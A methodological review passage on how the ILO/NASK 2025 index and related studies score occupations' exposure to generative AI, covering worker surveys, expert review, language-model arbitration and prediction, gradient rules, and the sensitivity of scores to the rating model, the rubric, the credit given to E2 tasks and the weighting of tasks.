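At the end of 2024 Gmyrek and colleagues, by then a team of eight from the ILO and NASK, had three models score all 29,753 Polish tasks in a similar exercise. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5. All three gave clerical tasks the highest scores, but they differed on other occupations. Gemini scored most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6, while the two OpenAI models used more of the scale. The researchers could not tell from the scores which model to trust, so they collected human judgements and used them to guide the models.

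| Step | Who judged | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker survey | 1,535 Polish workers | 2,861 Polish tasks |
| Expert review | Labour-market specialists, who saw the workers' average | 608 of the 2,861 |
| Arbitration | GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 | The same 608 |
| Extension | The same two models | The other 2,253 |
| Prediction for ISCO-08 | A language model with scored examples | 3,265 ISCO-08 tasks |
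| Final review | The study's authors | 364 ISCO-08 tasks, 64 of them in a group discussion |
| Prediction for Poland | A language model with more scored examples | All 29,753 Polish tasks |

The authors reviewed 364 of the 3,265 ISCO-08 tasks in the final index. A language model predicted the scores of the other 2,901 (89 percent) from examples that people had helped to score.

### The worker survey

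The researchers wanted a sample of tasks that would represent each of the nine civilian major groups, such as managers or clerical support workers. They used the standard formula for estimating a proportion, with a 95 percent confidence level (Z = 1.96), a margin of error E of 5 percentage points, and p = 0.5, the value that gives the largest and safest sample:

n = Z² × p × (1 − p) / E² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

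A correction then reduces the sample for small groups:

adjusted n = n / (1 + (n − 1)/N),

where N is the number of tasks in the group. For the 768 clerical tasks this gives 256, and for the 8,715 professional tasks it gives 368. So the survey covered a third of all clerical tasks but only 4 percent of professional ones. It also covered whole groups much better than single occupations. With 368 tasks spread over 721 professional occupations, at least 353 of those occupations contributed no task at all.

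The survey ran on a large Polish online research platform. Each respondent rated 35 random tasks from their own major group. The researchers chose that number after testing how soon people got tired. They wanted at least 20 answers per task, because the ILO's statisticians treat figures from fewer than 16 respondents as unreliable.

Before giving their ratings, respondents read a short text on generative AI. It distinguished the technology from other AI, such as a camera that reads licence plates and raises a car park barrier, and listed five things generative AI can do: write in a particular person's style, translate, read text aloud, write computer code, and create or describe images. Half of the respondents had never used a generative AI tool, and another 26 percent used one only a few times a year.

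The 1,640 respondents gave 57,400 answers. Gmyrek and colleagues dropped 105 people who had answered "don't know" to more than half of their tasks, and then removed the remaining 1,167 "don't know" answers. This left 1,535 people and 52,558 ratings, an average of about 18 per task, which was slightly fewer than planned but above the threshold of 16. "Don't know" answers were twice as common in manual and technical groups as elsewhere. One of the three tasks that drew the most was running the centrifuges and filters that separate fermented milk into yeast slurry.

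The survey's main weakness is that few respondents did the work they were rating. For 91.5 percent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues warned them of this in the questionnaire and asked them to rate unfamiliar tasks from "both experience and intuition". They correctly point out that exact matches were unlikely with 368 tasks drawn from 8,715, but this follows from their decision to match people to tasks by major group. O\*NET matches them by occupation, which costs far more.

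Gmyrek and colleagues considered giving more weight to ratings from people who did the task or used AI often, but decided against it because these groups were small. They also doubted that they could recognize a good rater, since someone who expects AI to transform their profession completely may be well informed or just anxious. This decision probably affected the results, because people who did a task tended to rate it as more automatable than those who did not, and the difference grew with their experience of AI. They describe the regressions behind this finding as exploratory.

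The scores also varied by gender. Men in clerical jobs and women in craft and machine-operating jobs, the minority in each case, rated the tasks in those jobs as more automatable than the other gender did. The researchers suggest that men and women in the same broad group may do different tasks.

Many raters knew neither the task nor the technology well, so some tasks that clearly belong at the bottom of the scale averaged near the middle. Welding averaged 0.43, and running a card game at a casino table averaged 0.55. Gmyrek and colleagues treated the survey as a starting point and meant the next steps to correct such errors.

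### The expert review

Gmyrek and colleagues chose experts from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry for their knowledge of labour markets and of how people carry out tasks, and did not require expertise in building AI. They argued that technology specialists tend to overstate what machines can do, and cited old forecasts about garment production that had underestimated how hard it is for a machine to stitch soft fabric. Choosing experts this way guards against the optimism that other expert panels have shown, but it does not bring in people with first-hand knowledge of the tasks.

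The experts could not rate all 2,861 tasks, so the researchers grouped similar tasks and sampled from each group:

1. They divided the tasks of each major group into four bands by their average survey score: up to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.5, and above 0.5.
2. They used an OpenAI model to turn each task description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
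3. Within each band they clustered the tasks by these numbers. They used Ward's method, which merges groups step by step while keeping the differences inside each group small, and decided by eye where to stop merging.
4. They drew about a fifth of the tasks, with at least one and at most five from each cluster.

This produced 608 tasks. For each one, the experts saw the occupation, the description and the workers' average score. They entered a different score only if they disagreed with the average.

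Experts who see a score before judging it may stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring. In a Delphi exercise, experts see the group's answers only after giving their own. In the ILO review, an unchanged score could mean that the expert agreed with the workers or had no strong view. Large corrections are easier to trust, because anchoring would have made them smaller.

The experts often changed the workers' scores by a large amount. For craft workers, machine operators and farmers, they consistently gave lower scores than the workers had, because generative AI cannot handle materials. For clerical workers and professionals, they raised the scores of some tasks and lowered others. Gmyrek and colleagues do not report how many experts rated each task or how closely the experts agreed, so readers cannot tell whether an expert score reflects a consensus or an average of very different opinions.

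### Two language models as arbitrators

The researchers now had two scores for each of the 608 tasks, and the two were often far apart. Averaging them would have given welding a score of 0.24, which is still too high for a task that a chatbot cannot do at all. Instead, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 to propose and justify a score after considering the task and the current abilities of generative AI. They averaged the two models' proposals, read the justifications and found no serious inconsistencies.

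These six tasks had some of the largest corrections.

| Task | Workers | Experts | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game, from checking the cards to paying out | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Installing robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating finances for a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
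| Organizing themed activities for different age groups | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Keeping records of classes with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o justified the welding score by the skilled physical work involved. It justified the household budget score by the structured calculations, since AI can produce templates and simulate financial scenarios. Both corrections seem right, but the justifications are less reliable as explanations of the exact numbers. For the records of children's classes, for example, GPT-4o wrote that its score was closer to the experts' figure, although 0.30 is almost exactly halfway between 0.16 and 0.43.

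The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by more than 0.2 on only three tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues see this as evidence that models converge when they have enough background. A simpler explanation is that both models were given the same two human scores. In all six examples, the result lies between those scores or equals one of them. Two models that choose from the same narrow range will usually agree, even if the right score is outside it.

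The prompt may also have affected the outcome. To keep the models from automatically siding with the experts, the researchers described the workers as having "practical knowledge of the work" and the experts as having more theoretical knowledge. Both descriptions are questionable, because most of the workers did not do the tasks and the researchers had selected the experts for their understanding of real workplaces.

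The same two models then adjusted the scores of the other 2,253 tasks, which no expert had seen. For each task, the researchers gave the models the adjusted scores of similar tasks from the same major group and survey band. If the experts had cut the score of one welding task from 0.43 to 0.05, for example, the models could apply a similar cut to related tasks that workers had also rated too highly. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.95, and the researchers again averaged them.

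### Predicting scores for every task

The 2,861 adjusted scores became a reference set for predicting the scores of the remaining tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues put examples from this set into the prompt instead of retraining a model on it, because the set was small and training is expensive. For each new task, the prompt included the 50 highest-scoring tasks in the set, the 50 lowest-scoring ones, and the 30 closest in meaning to the new task.

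To test the method, they held back 20 percent of the adjusted tasks, had the model predict their scores, and compared the predictions with the scores from the earlier steps.

| Tasks held back | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an expert score | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Without an expert score | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

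The predictions were typically off by 0.05 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were worse for tasks that no expert had rated. Gmyrek and colleagues explain that the models had already predicted those scores once, so a second prediction adds a new error to the old one.

An error of this size matters little for a single task, and much of it cancels out in an occupation's average. If the errors on seven tasks were independent, the error in their average would be about 0.03 or 0.04. But the test measures only how well a model reproduces scores that other models had arbitrated, not whether those scores were right. The researchers also kept adjusting the prompt until it performed well in validation, so errors on new tasks may be somewhat larger than those in the table.

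### The final review

The researchers compared their predicted scores for the ISCO-08 tasks with GPT-4's scores from 2023 and picked out the 364 tasks whose score had changed by more than 25 percent of its 2023 value. Because the threshold was relative, tasks with low scores needed a much smaller change to qualify. The score had to change by more than 0.05 for a task that scored 0.2 in 2023, and by more than 0.2 for one that scored 0.8.

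The co-authors then held what they call a mini survey, in which each chose between the old and new scores. They still disagreed about 64 tasks, so they discussed these as a group until they reached a consensus and agreed on a justification.

The study's abstract describes this stage as "Delphi-style discussions among a smaller group of international experts". The description fits only loosely, since the members knew one another and talked openly. These experts had also designed the method, and two of them, Paweł Gmyrek and Janine Berg, had co-written the 2023 study whose scores they were now comparing with the new ones. Using people who know the scoring rule well is efficient and probably makes the scores more consistent. But it is not an independent check, and the review could not find errors that GPT-4 in 2023 and the new method had both made, because the group only discussed tasks whose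 scores differed.

The researchers used the results of the review as a second set of reference scores. With both sets, the model predicted scores for all 29,753 Polish tasks. The researchers then compared occupation averages from the Polish list with those from ISCO-08 and found a correlation of 0.92. In the NASK–ILO team's later report on Poland, *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy*, Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025) treat this as confirmation that the method is highly credible.

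Replacing ISCO-08's seven or so tasks per occupation with a list about nine times as long barely changes the overall ranking of occupations. But both lists were scored with the same method, using largely the same examples, so any bias in the method would affect both. Part of the correlation between the two rankings must also come from the large and obvious gap between desk jobs and manual ones.

### From task scores to gradients

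In its 2023 study, the ILO sorted occupations into those with potential for automation, those with potential for augmentation, and a group in between that it called "the big unknown", which was hard to interpret. The 2025 index replaces these groups with four levels of exposure, called gradients, and two categories for occupations that are barely exposed or not exposed. An occupation's placement depends on the mean of its task scores and their standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the scores vary.

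| Category | Rule | Example (mean, SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | Mean at least 0.6, and mean − SD at least 0.5 | Accounting and bookkeeping clerks (0.64, 0.07) |
| Gradient 3 | Mean from 0.5 to below 0.6, and mean + SD at least 0.5 | General receptionists (0.57, 0.17) |
| Gradient 2 | Mean from 0.4 to below 0.5, and mean + SD at least 0.5 | Bookmakers and croupiers (0.45, 0.19) |
| Gradient 1 | Mean below 0.4, and mean + SD at least 0.5 | Car, taxi and van drivers (0.28, 0.23) |
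| Minimal exposure | None of the above, mean below 0.5, and mean + SD above 0.4 | Lawyers (0.36, 0.09) |
| Not exposed | Everything else | Roofers (0.13, 0.08) |

Two invented occupations with five tasks each illustrate the arithmetic. The first has scores of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. Their mean is 0.66 and their SD about 0.04, so mean − SD is 0.62. Both the mean and mean − SD meet the thresholds for Gradient 4. AI could do a large part of every task, so the worker has no clearly protected task.

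The second occupation has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.34 and the SD is about 0.26, so mean + SD is about 0.60, which puts the occupation in Gradient 1. AI could do much of two tasks and hardly any of the other three. Gmyrek and colleagues associate this pattern with what they used to call augmentation, because most of the job still needs a person.

The index places 13 occupations in Gradient 4, 38 in Gradient 3, 44 in Gradient 2 and 17 in Gradient 1. Using the spread of task scores as well as the mean improves on a simple average, which would give the same score to a job with five middling tasks and a job with two highly exposed tasks and three safe ones. The rules still have quirks that matter to users of the categories.

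The ILO's description of Gradient 3 as having "high task variability" is misleading. An occupation with a mean of at least 0.5 always has a mean + SD of at least 0.5, so the second half of the rule has no effect. Gradient 3 includes systems administrators (SD 0.05) and librarians (SD 0.04), although the tasks within each occupation have nearly identical scores.

The categories also do not rank occupations by average exposure. Telecommunications engineering technicians have a mean of 0.45 but fall under minimal exposure, because their task scores vary so little that mean + SD reaches only 0.49. Taxi drivers, with a mean of 0.28, are in Gradient 1. This follows from counting an occupation as exposed if some of its tasks are.

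Several occupations are very close to a boundary between gradients. Four of the 13 occupations in Gradient 4 have a mean of 0.60, while translators and interpreters, at 0.59, are in Gradient 3. General office clerks have a mean of 0.60 and an SD of 0.10, so they only just meet both conditions for Gradient 4. Since the prediction error alone could move an average by 0.03 or 0.04, the 0.01 difference between office clerks and translators means little.

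The mean and the SD both count all tasks equally. Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which comes from the task lists, and suggest borrowing weights from O\*NET or asking workers directly. Asking workers seems better, since O\*NET does not record working time either. Without weights, rare tasks can decide an occupation's category. In the second invented example, the occupation would be in Gradient 1 even if its two exposed tasks took up only an hour a month.

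### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The average score across occupations barely changed, from 0.30 in 2023 to 0.29 in 2025, but task scores within each occupation became much more similar. Clerical occupations remained the most exposed group, although their averages fell. In 2023 GPT-4 had scored tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments as high as 0.9. After two years of experience with the tools, Gmyrek and colleagues concluded that such tasks still need substantial human effort and that the old scores had been too high.

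Scores rose for web and media developers, database specialists, and several financial and software occupations. The researchers attribute this to AI's growing abilities. Models in 2023 mostly produced text, while by 2025 they could also work with images, audio and video, and had begun to carry out multi-step tasks in other software.

These explanations are plausible, but comparing the two indices cannot separate changes in AI from changes in method. AI did not get worse at taking notes between 2023 and 2025, so the fall in clerical scores must come from the new way of scoring. The new method could also explain some of the rise in software scores. It probably explains the narrower spread, because averaging many people's ratings tends to remove very high and very low scores. Even data entry clerks, the most exposed occupation, average only 0.70. The two indices are therefore poorly suited to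 measuring how fast exposure is growing.

The 2025 scores describe AI at the start of that year, and some already looked low then. Software developers have a mean of 0.53, slightly less than telephone switchboard operators at 0.54. The WORKBank experts, who gave their ratings in early 2025, were more optimistic about AI's ability to program. The ILO's survey described generative AI as a tool that could turn specified tasks into code, a much narrower ability than planning, writing and testing a program.

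The publication dates can also confuse readers. An adapted version of the 2023 study appeared in a Polish economics journal in September 2025, after the new index, but it still contains GPT-4's original scores.

### Scores for Polish occupations

Gmyrek and colleagues published their task scores for ISCO-08, and Gmyrek's interactive chart, *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*, arranges them by occupation. In June 2025 Troszyński and colleagues added scores for 2,539 occupations in the more detailed Polish classification. They placed 27 in Gradient 4, 182 in Gradient 3, 341 in Gradient 2 and 81 in Gradient 1. Another 614 have minimal exposure, and 1,294, or 51 percent of the total, have none.

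The Polish list's extra detail helps where ISCO-08 combines very different jobs. ISCO-08 puts bookmakers in the same unit group as croupiers, who have to shuffle and deal cards, and the group is in Gradient 2, while the Polish scores put bookmakers in Gradient 4. Accountants are in Gradient 3 under ISCO-08, but the Polish list has a separate category for accounting specialists, which is in Gradient 4.

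It also makes individual mistakes easier to see. An invoice clerk's seven tasks in the Polish list have these scores:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Issuing sales invoices | 0.75 |
| Keeping the register of business partners | 0.72 |
| Issuing corrected invoices | 0.68 |
| Filing copies of sales documents | 0.68 |
| Preparing sales registers | 0.68 |
| Checking and accepting correction notes | 0.65 |
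| Organizing the workstation to meet safety, fire, environmental and ergonomic rules | 0.65 |

The score of 0.65 for the last task is hard to defend, because generative AI can advise on where to put a desk and a chair but cannot move them. A similar task for a roofer, organizing the workplace and the routes for carrying materials, scores only 0.25. The clerk's other tasks may have influenced the model's prediction.

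If this score were corrected to 0.10, the clerk's mean would still be 0.61, but the SD would rise to 0.21 and mean − SD would fall to 0.40. The occupation would then fail the test for Gradient 4, the test for Gradient 3, which requires a mean below 0.6, and every other test in the table. Read literally, the rules would classify invoice clerks as not exposed. No ISCO-08 occupation currently falls into this gap in the rules, because all those with a mean of 0.6 or more have similar scores for all their tasks. Researchers who apply the rules to other task lists should check for it.

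The proofreader's entry contains a different kind of error. One of its tasks is to check line by line, at the printing house, text set on a Linotype, a machine that cast lines of type from molten metal and that printers largely abandoned decades ago. The task's score of 0.68, accurate or not, counts as much as any other in the occupation's average, even though almost no proofreader does the task any more.

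None of the ILO's checks could have removed it, because they all concerned the scores. The researchers relied on the Polish labour ministry and ISCO-08 for the task lists.

Troszyński and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which users look up their occupation, keep only the tasks they actually do, and work out a personal exposure score. On NASK's public website, *How will generative AI affect the labour market?*, people can search for a profession and see which tasks AI might automate. If NASK recorded which tasks people kept, it could begin to validate the task list, although the site's users would not be a random sample of each occupation.

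Troszyński and colleagues also compared the index with the expectations of Polish workers in a separate survey from December 2024. Among workers in Gradients 3 and 4, 29.8 percent expected major changes to their occupation, or its complete transformation, within five years, compared with 17.1 percent of those in occupations classed as not exposed. The researchers could match the index to only 1,757 of the 2,168 workers in the sample, mostly because the others had typed in job titles that did not fit the classification or belonged to occupations without task lists. The result suggests that the index roughly agrees with workers' expectations. It is a weak test of the scores, because most of these workers had little experience of AI and the index was built partly on the opinions of Polish workers like them.

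## How much scores change with the rater, the rubric and the task weights

The ILO changed most of its method at once between 2023 and 2025, but other researchers have changed only one or two choices at a time. In their results, the ranking of occupations by exposure is fairly stable, while the number of jobs that count as exposed can change by a factor of ten or more.

### Nine models, one rubric

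In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Golo Henseke and five co-authors had nine language models rate 44 general work activities, such as selling, reading long reports and lifting heavy objects. The activities come from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers rate how important each one is to their job. Each model rated every activity separately for 25 broad occupation groups, 1,100 combinations in all, because an activity such as selling means different things in a shop and in a software company.

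The rubric resembles the one Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023, with two changes. The threshold is a time saving of 25 percent instead of 50, and the model assigns a probability to each of the four classes instead of choosing one. Suppose it gives "analysing complex problems" for corporate managers a probability of 0.3 for E0, 0.4 for E1, 0.2 for E2 and 0.1 for E3. With half credit for E2 and E3, the score is 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.55. A worker's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how important the worker says each activity is.

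The models ranked work by exposure in a similar order. The rank correlation between any two of them across the 1,100 combinations was between 0.74 and 0.92. But their scores differed in level, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1 percent with one model and 38 percent with another. Average exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46, but many jobs have similar scores, so a model that scores slightly higher moves a large group of them above 0.5.

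Henseke and colleagues also measured how closely the rankings of the 1,100 combinations match when two ratings differ in only one respect. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| What changes | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Random seed, same model | 0.96 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), 0.89 (GPT-4o) |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
| Company that makes the model | 0.76 |
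| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |

Running the same model again hardly changes its ratings, so it is a poor test of their reliability. Ratings from different versions of Google's Gemini differ about as much as ratings from different companies' models, so a check that uses one model from each company can still miss much of the variation.

The question put to the model can matter more than the choice of model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used the original 2023 rubric and had to pick a single class, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.57 with its ranking under the new rubric. That is lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models, although part of the drop comes from the many ties that a three-value score produces. Raising the threshold from 25 to 50 percent cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29 to 4 percent but barely changed the order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

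Averaging several models removes some errors. Henseke and colleagues break a rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + bias shared by all models + the model's own bias + noise.

Averaging over nine models shrinks the last two terms and raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for all nine. The 0.96 measures consistency rather than accuracy, and averaging doesn't reduce the bias the models share. They were probably all trained on the same articles about which jobs AI will affect, and if those articles are wrong, all nine will be wrong in the same way.

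### What the disagreement does to labour-market estimates

Yin, Vu and Persico had already found in 2026 that switching the rating model can change a study's conclusions. Henseke and colleagues therefore ran each of their labour-market analyses nine times, once with each model's scores. They reported all nine results, along with a combined estimate whose variance is

average sampling variance + (1 + 1/9) × variance of the nine estimates.

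The formula comes from Donald Rubin's work on missing data. It serves only as a rough summary here because the nine models were picked by hand, not at random.

The estimates below compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones after the end of 2022. The two groups are one interquartile range of exposure apart, or half of the ranking. A value of −0.020 means a fall of about 2 percent for the more exposed group relative to the less exposed one.

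| Outcome | Nine separate estimates | Combined estimate | Share of variance due to the choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | −0.023 to −0.018 | −0.020 | 5% |
| New job adverts | All negative | −0.137 | 92% |
| New job adverts, allowing for remote work | −0.015 to +0.167 | +0.094, not significant | 98% |

All nine models lead to the same conclusion about pay. For job adverts, the conclusion depends on the model once the analysis controls for how many people in an occupation work from home. Seven models then give a significant increase in adverts for exposed occupations, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro give almost no change.

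The likely reason is that exposed occupations are mostly ones people can do from home (the correlation is 0.82). Controlling for remote work removes most of the variation in exposure, and the models disagree about most of the rest. The results for pay and adverts don't identify an effect of AI, because both were already falling behind in exposed occupations before ChatGPT.

### Seven models, with and without evidence

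Mouchel and colleagues kept the 50 percent threshold and varied how much the raters knew. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to label all 18,796 pairs of task and occupation in O\*NET. Each model did this twice. In one run it saw only the task, a description of the occupation and an updated rubric. In the other it also received:

- up to five relevant passages from a collection of news articles and research abstracts;
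- six O\*NET survey results about the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face;
- instructions to split the task into two to five subtasks and base the label on those that take the most time.

The researchers then combined the seven scores in two ways. One is a plain average. The other, which they call calibration, uses model weights that add up to 1 and are chosen to bring the combined score as close as possible to a measure of how much people use Claude for each task. The results below use half credit for E2 and E3.

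| Scores | Average task score | Workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.35 | 36.2 million (28%) |
| Seven models, no evidence, plain average | 0.47 | 69.0 million (53%) |
| Seven models, no evidence, calibrated | 0.38 | 49.9 million (38%) |
| Seven models, with evidence, plain average | 0.31 | 39.0 million (30%) |
| Seven models, with evidence, calibrated | 0.26 | 30.1 million (23%) |

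Every row uses employment figures from May 2021, so the differences come entirely from the scores.

The extra information cuts the number of exposed workers by 20 to 30 million. Mouchel and colleagues tested it as a package, so they cannot say whether the articles, the survey results or the subtask instructions made the difference. Judging by the labels that changed, it was probably the instructions. In 2023 GPT-4 gave E1 to both flight attendants' announcements of delays and phlebotomists' explanations of how they take blood. Both are E0 in the new scores, which use the extra information. A chatbot could write the words in seconds, but that would save little time because the worker still has to be there to say them.

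Calibration lowers the scores because only 7.6 percent of tasks have any recorded use in the Claude data, which makes the model with the lowest scores the closest fit. Alibaba's Qwen3 received 51 percent of the weight, and two of the seven models received none.

Calibration also makes the scores reflect the habits of Claude's users, who are concentrated in knowledge work. Among workers in the lowest-paid fifth, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7 percent on the 2023 scores to 0.5 percent in the calibrated version with evidence. In the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34 to 38 percent. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do, which seems right.

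Some occupations' scores change a lot in the calibrated version with evidence. General pediatricians drop from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Nobody has properly checked which set of scores is closer to the truth. During development, four people and three other AI models chose between old and new labels, but the team had picked cases that favoured its own labels and says the results are not evidence. The seven models may also be too cautious, because they are fairly small and had to judge the abilities of much larger ones.

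### How much credit E2 tasks should get

Whether the new scores show more or less exposure than those of 2023 depends on how much weight E2 and E3 tasks get relative to E1 tasks, which the raters do not choose. When given the extra evidence, the seven new models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with GPT-4's 41 percent in 2023, but six of them put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did. In general, the new models were more likely than GPT-4 to count a task as exposed when a chatbot could help by itself, and much less likely when someone would still have to build the software.

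If δ (delta) is the credit for each E2 or E3 task, an occupation with equally weighted tasks has a score of

share of E1 + δ × share of E2 and E3.

The credit given to E2 tasks can change which rater finds more exposure, even when the labels stay the same. Suppose an older rater puts one of an occupation's ten tasks in E1 and five in E2, while a newer rater puts three in E1 and one in E2. With no credit for E2, the older rater's score is 0.1 and the newer rater's is 0.3. With half credit, both scores are 0.35. With full credit, the older rater's score is 0.6 and the newer rater's is 0.4.

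The same thing happens with the real scores. The table gives the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations scoring above 0.5. Both sets of new scores use the extra evidence.

| Credit for E2 and E3 (δ) | GPT-4, 2023 | New scores, plain average | New scores, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
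| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The plain average of the new scores gives two and a half times as many exposed workers as the 2023 scores when E2 gets no credit, but a third fewer when E2 gets full credit. The 2023 count is more sensitive to this choice, growing more than thirteenfold between no credit and full credit, because GPT-4 gave so many E2 labels.

The ranking of occupations is less sensitive, but it still changes. The calibrated scores and the 2023 scores have a rank correlation of 0.92 when E2 gets half credit or more, but only 0.54 when it gets none.

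Mouchel and colleagues argue that the credit for E2 depends on what the index is for. A government planning ten years of training might reasonably count software that does not exist yet, while one deciding whom to help this year might not. But the choice also depends on a prediction of whether firms will build and buy the software, which evidence can inform.

Henseke and colleagues compared how strongly E1 exposure and E2/E3 exposure predict whether British workers say they use AI software, and took the ratio as an estimate of δ. The ratio averaged 0.33 across eight of the nine models and was above 2 for the ninth, GLM 5.2. The estimates are imprecise, and for six of the nine models the confidence interval includes the conventional 0.5. Using each model's own estimate instead of 0.5 hardly changed how well the index predicted use. The ratios may be too low for today because the survey dates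 from 2023 and 2024, early in the spread of AI.

### Four ways to weight tasks

Scores also depend on how much each task counts within its occupation. The ILO uses the simplest method, which counts all tasks equally. Eloundou and colleagues often gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Others have used importance ratings, or a mixture of importance, relevance and frequency. None of these weights measures the time workers spend on each task, which is the natural weight for a score about saving time.

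Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate working time from O\*NET's frequency ratings. They convert each answer into a number of occurrences per year, from 1 for "yearly or less" through 260 for "daily" to 2,080 for "hourly or more", and count 0 for workers who do not do the task. The average, f, is the expected number of times a year that a worker does it. The weight of task *i* in occupation *k* is then

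w(k,i) = f(k,i) / Σ f(k,j),

where the sum runs over all the occupation's tasks. By this measure, the three biggest tasks make up about 31 percent of the average occupation. Mouchel and colleagues, whose team includes both Bouquet and Sheffi, use these weights in their index.

Weighting tasks by how often they are done assumes that every occurrence takes equally long. Suppose a survey researcher spends ten minutes each workday morning checking response rates and one month a year writing a report. The daily check counts 260 times and the report once, so the report gets less than half a percent of the two tasks' combined weight, although it takes about 80 percent of their hours.

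Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, long tasks. When they assumed that nonroutine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, the original weights explained 86 percent of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed five times as long, the figure fell to 56 percent. They argue that frequency affects the weights more than duration does, because frequency varies by a factor of 2,080 while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. The survey researcher's two tasks differ in duration by a factor of about a thousand, so that limit looks too low for office work.

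Their weights also show how much the share of pay counted as exposed depends on the credit given to E2 tasks. Under the 2023 labels, E1 tasks account for 15 percent of both labour input and pay. E2 tasks account for 42 percent of labour input but 51 percent of pay, because better-paid workers do more of them.

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, try to supply the missing durations. They first asked a language model outright how long each task takes, but the answers added up to more hours than people work. Their final method asks the model only for comparisons:

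1. They work out from O\*NET how often a typical worker does each task per day.
2. GPT-5.2 looks at pairs of tasks from the same occupation and says which takes longer to do once. They drop the pairs about which it is unsure.
3. They turn the comparisons into a ranking of the occupation's tasks by duration.
4. A computer program finds durations that follow this ranking and, multiplied by the frequencies, add up to a seven-hour day. Where several solutions fit, it picks the one with the largest gap between the longest and the shortest task.

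All four kinds of weight can be applied to the invented ten-task occupation from the discussion of the 2023 rubric, with two E1 tasks, three E2 tasks and five E0 tasks. Suppose that the E1 tasks are short messages that the worker sends often but rates as unimportant, so O\*NET lists them as supplemental. The worker does each E1 task three times a day, for about eight minutes at a time, and each of the other eight tasks once a day, for 45 to 60 minutes. The E1 tasks then take 10 percent of the working time, the E2 tasks 30 percent and the E0 tasks 60 percent.

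| Weights | Share of E1 | Share of E2 | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Core tasks count double | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Frequency | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With time weights, the beta score is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25, compared with 0.35 when all tasks count equally. Weighting by frequency moves the score in the wrong direction, to 0.54, because it counts an eight-minute message as much as an hour's work.

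Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find changes of this size, and larger, in real occupations. They measure the share of an occupation that AI could speed up by at least half, which is a stricter test than the beta score. When tasks are weighted by working time instead of counting core tasks double, the share falls from 44 to 16 percent for massage therapists, because planning and record-keeping take much less time than massage. It rises from 37 to 89 percent for actuaries, because they spend most of their day on statistical analysis. Weighting by time lowers the share for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones.

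Weighting tasks by time also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Those that drop out include travel agents, telemarketers and bookkeeping clerks, and those that come in include actuaries, economists and credit analysts. An occupation can drop out even if its score rises. The score for bookkeeping clerks rises from 76 to 80 percent, but the cutoff for the top 25 rises from 73 to 87 percent.

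The evidence for these weights is limited in some respects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, to rank their own tasks by duration. The method's rankings agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's did. This supports the method's ordering of tasks by duration, but not its estimates of hours. Other solutions that satisfy the same conditions differ from the published one by up to 1.5 hours a day on average, which the researchers call small in one place and "non-negligible" in another. Several of the occupations new to the top 25 have only one or two exposed tasks, so their ranks depend on a few estimates.

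It is puzzling that ranking tasks by frequency alone gives an order mostly unrelated to the estimated time shares, since frequency is one of the two factors in their estimate. Where the relationship is significant, it is negative on average. If they are right, the weights that Bouquet and Sheffi propose are a poor guide to working time. A survey asking workers how they divide their week among tasks would settle this better than more modelling. Until someone runs one, researchers can at least report their results under two sets of weights.

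### Where published indices disagree

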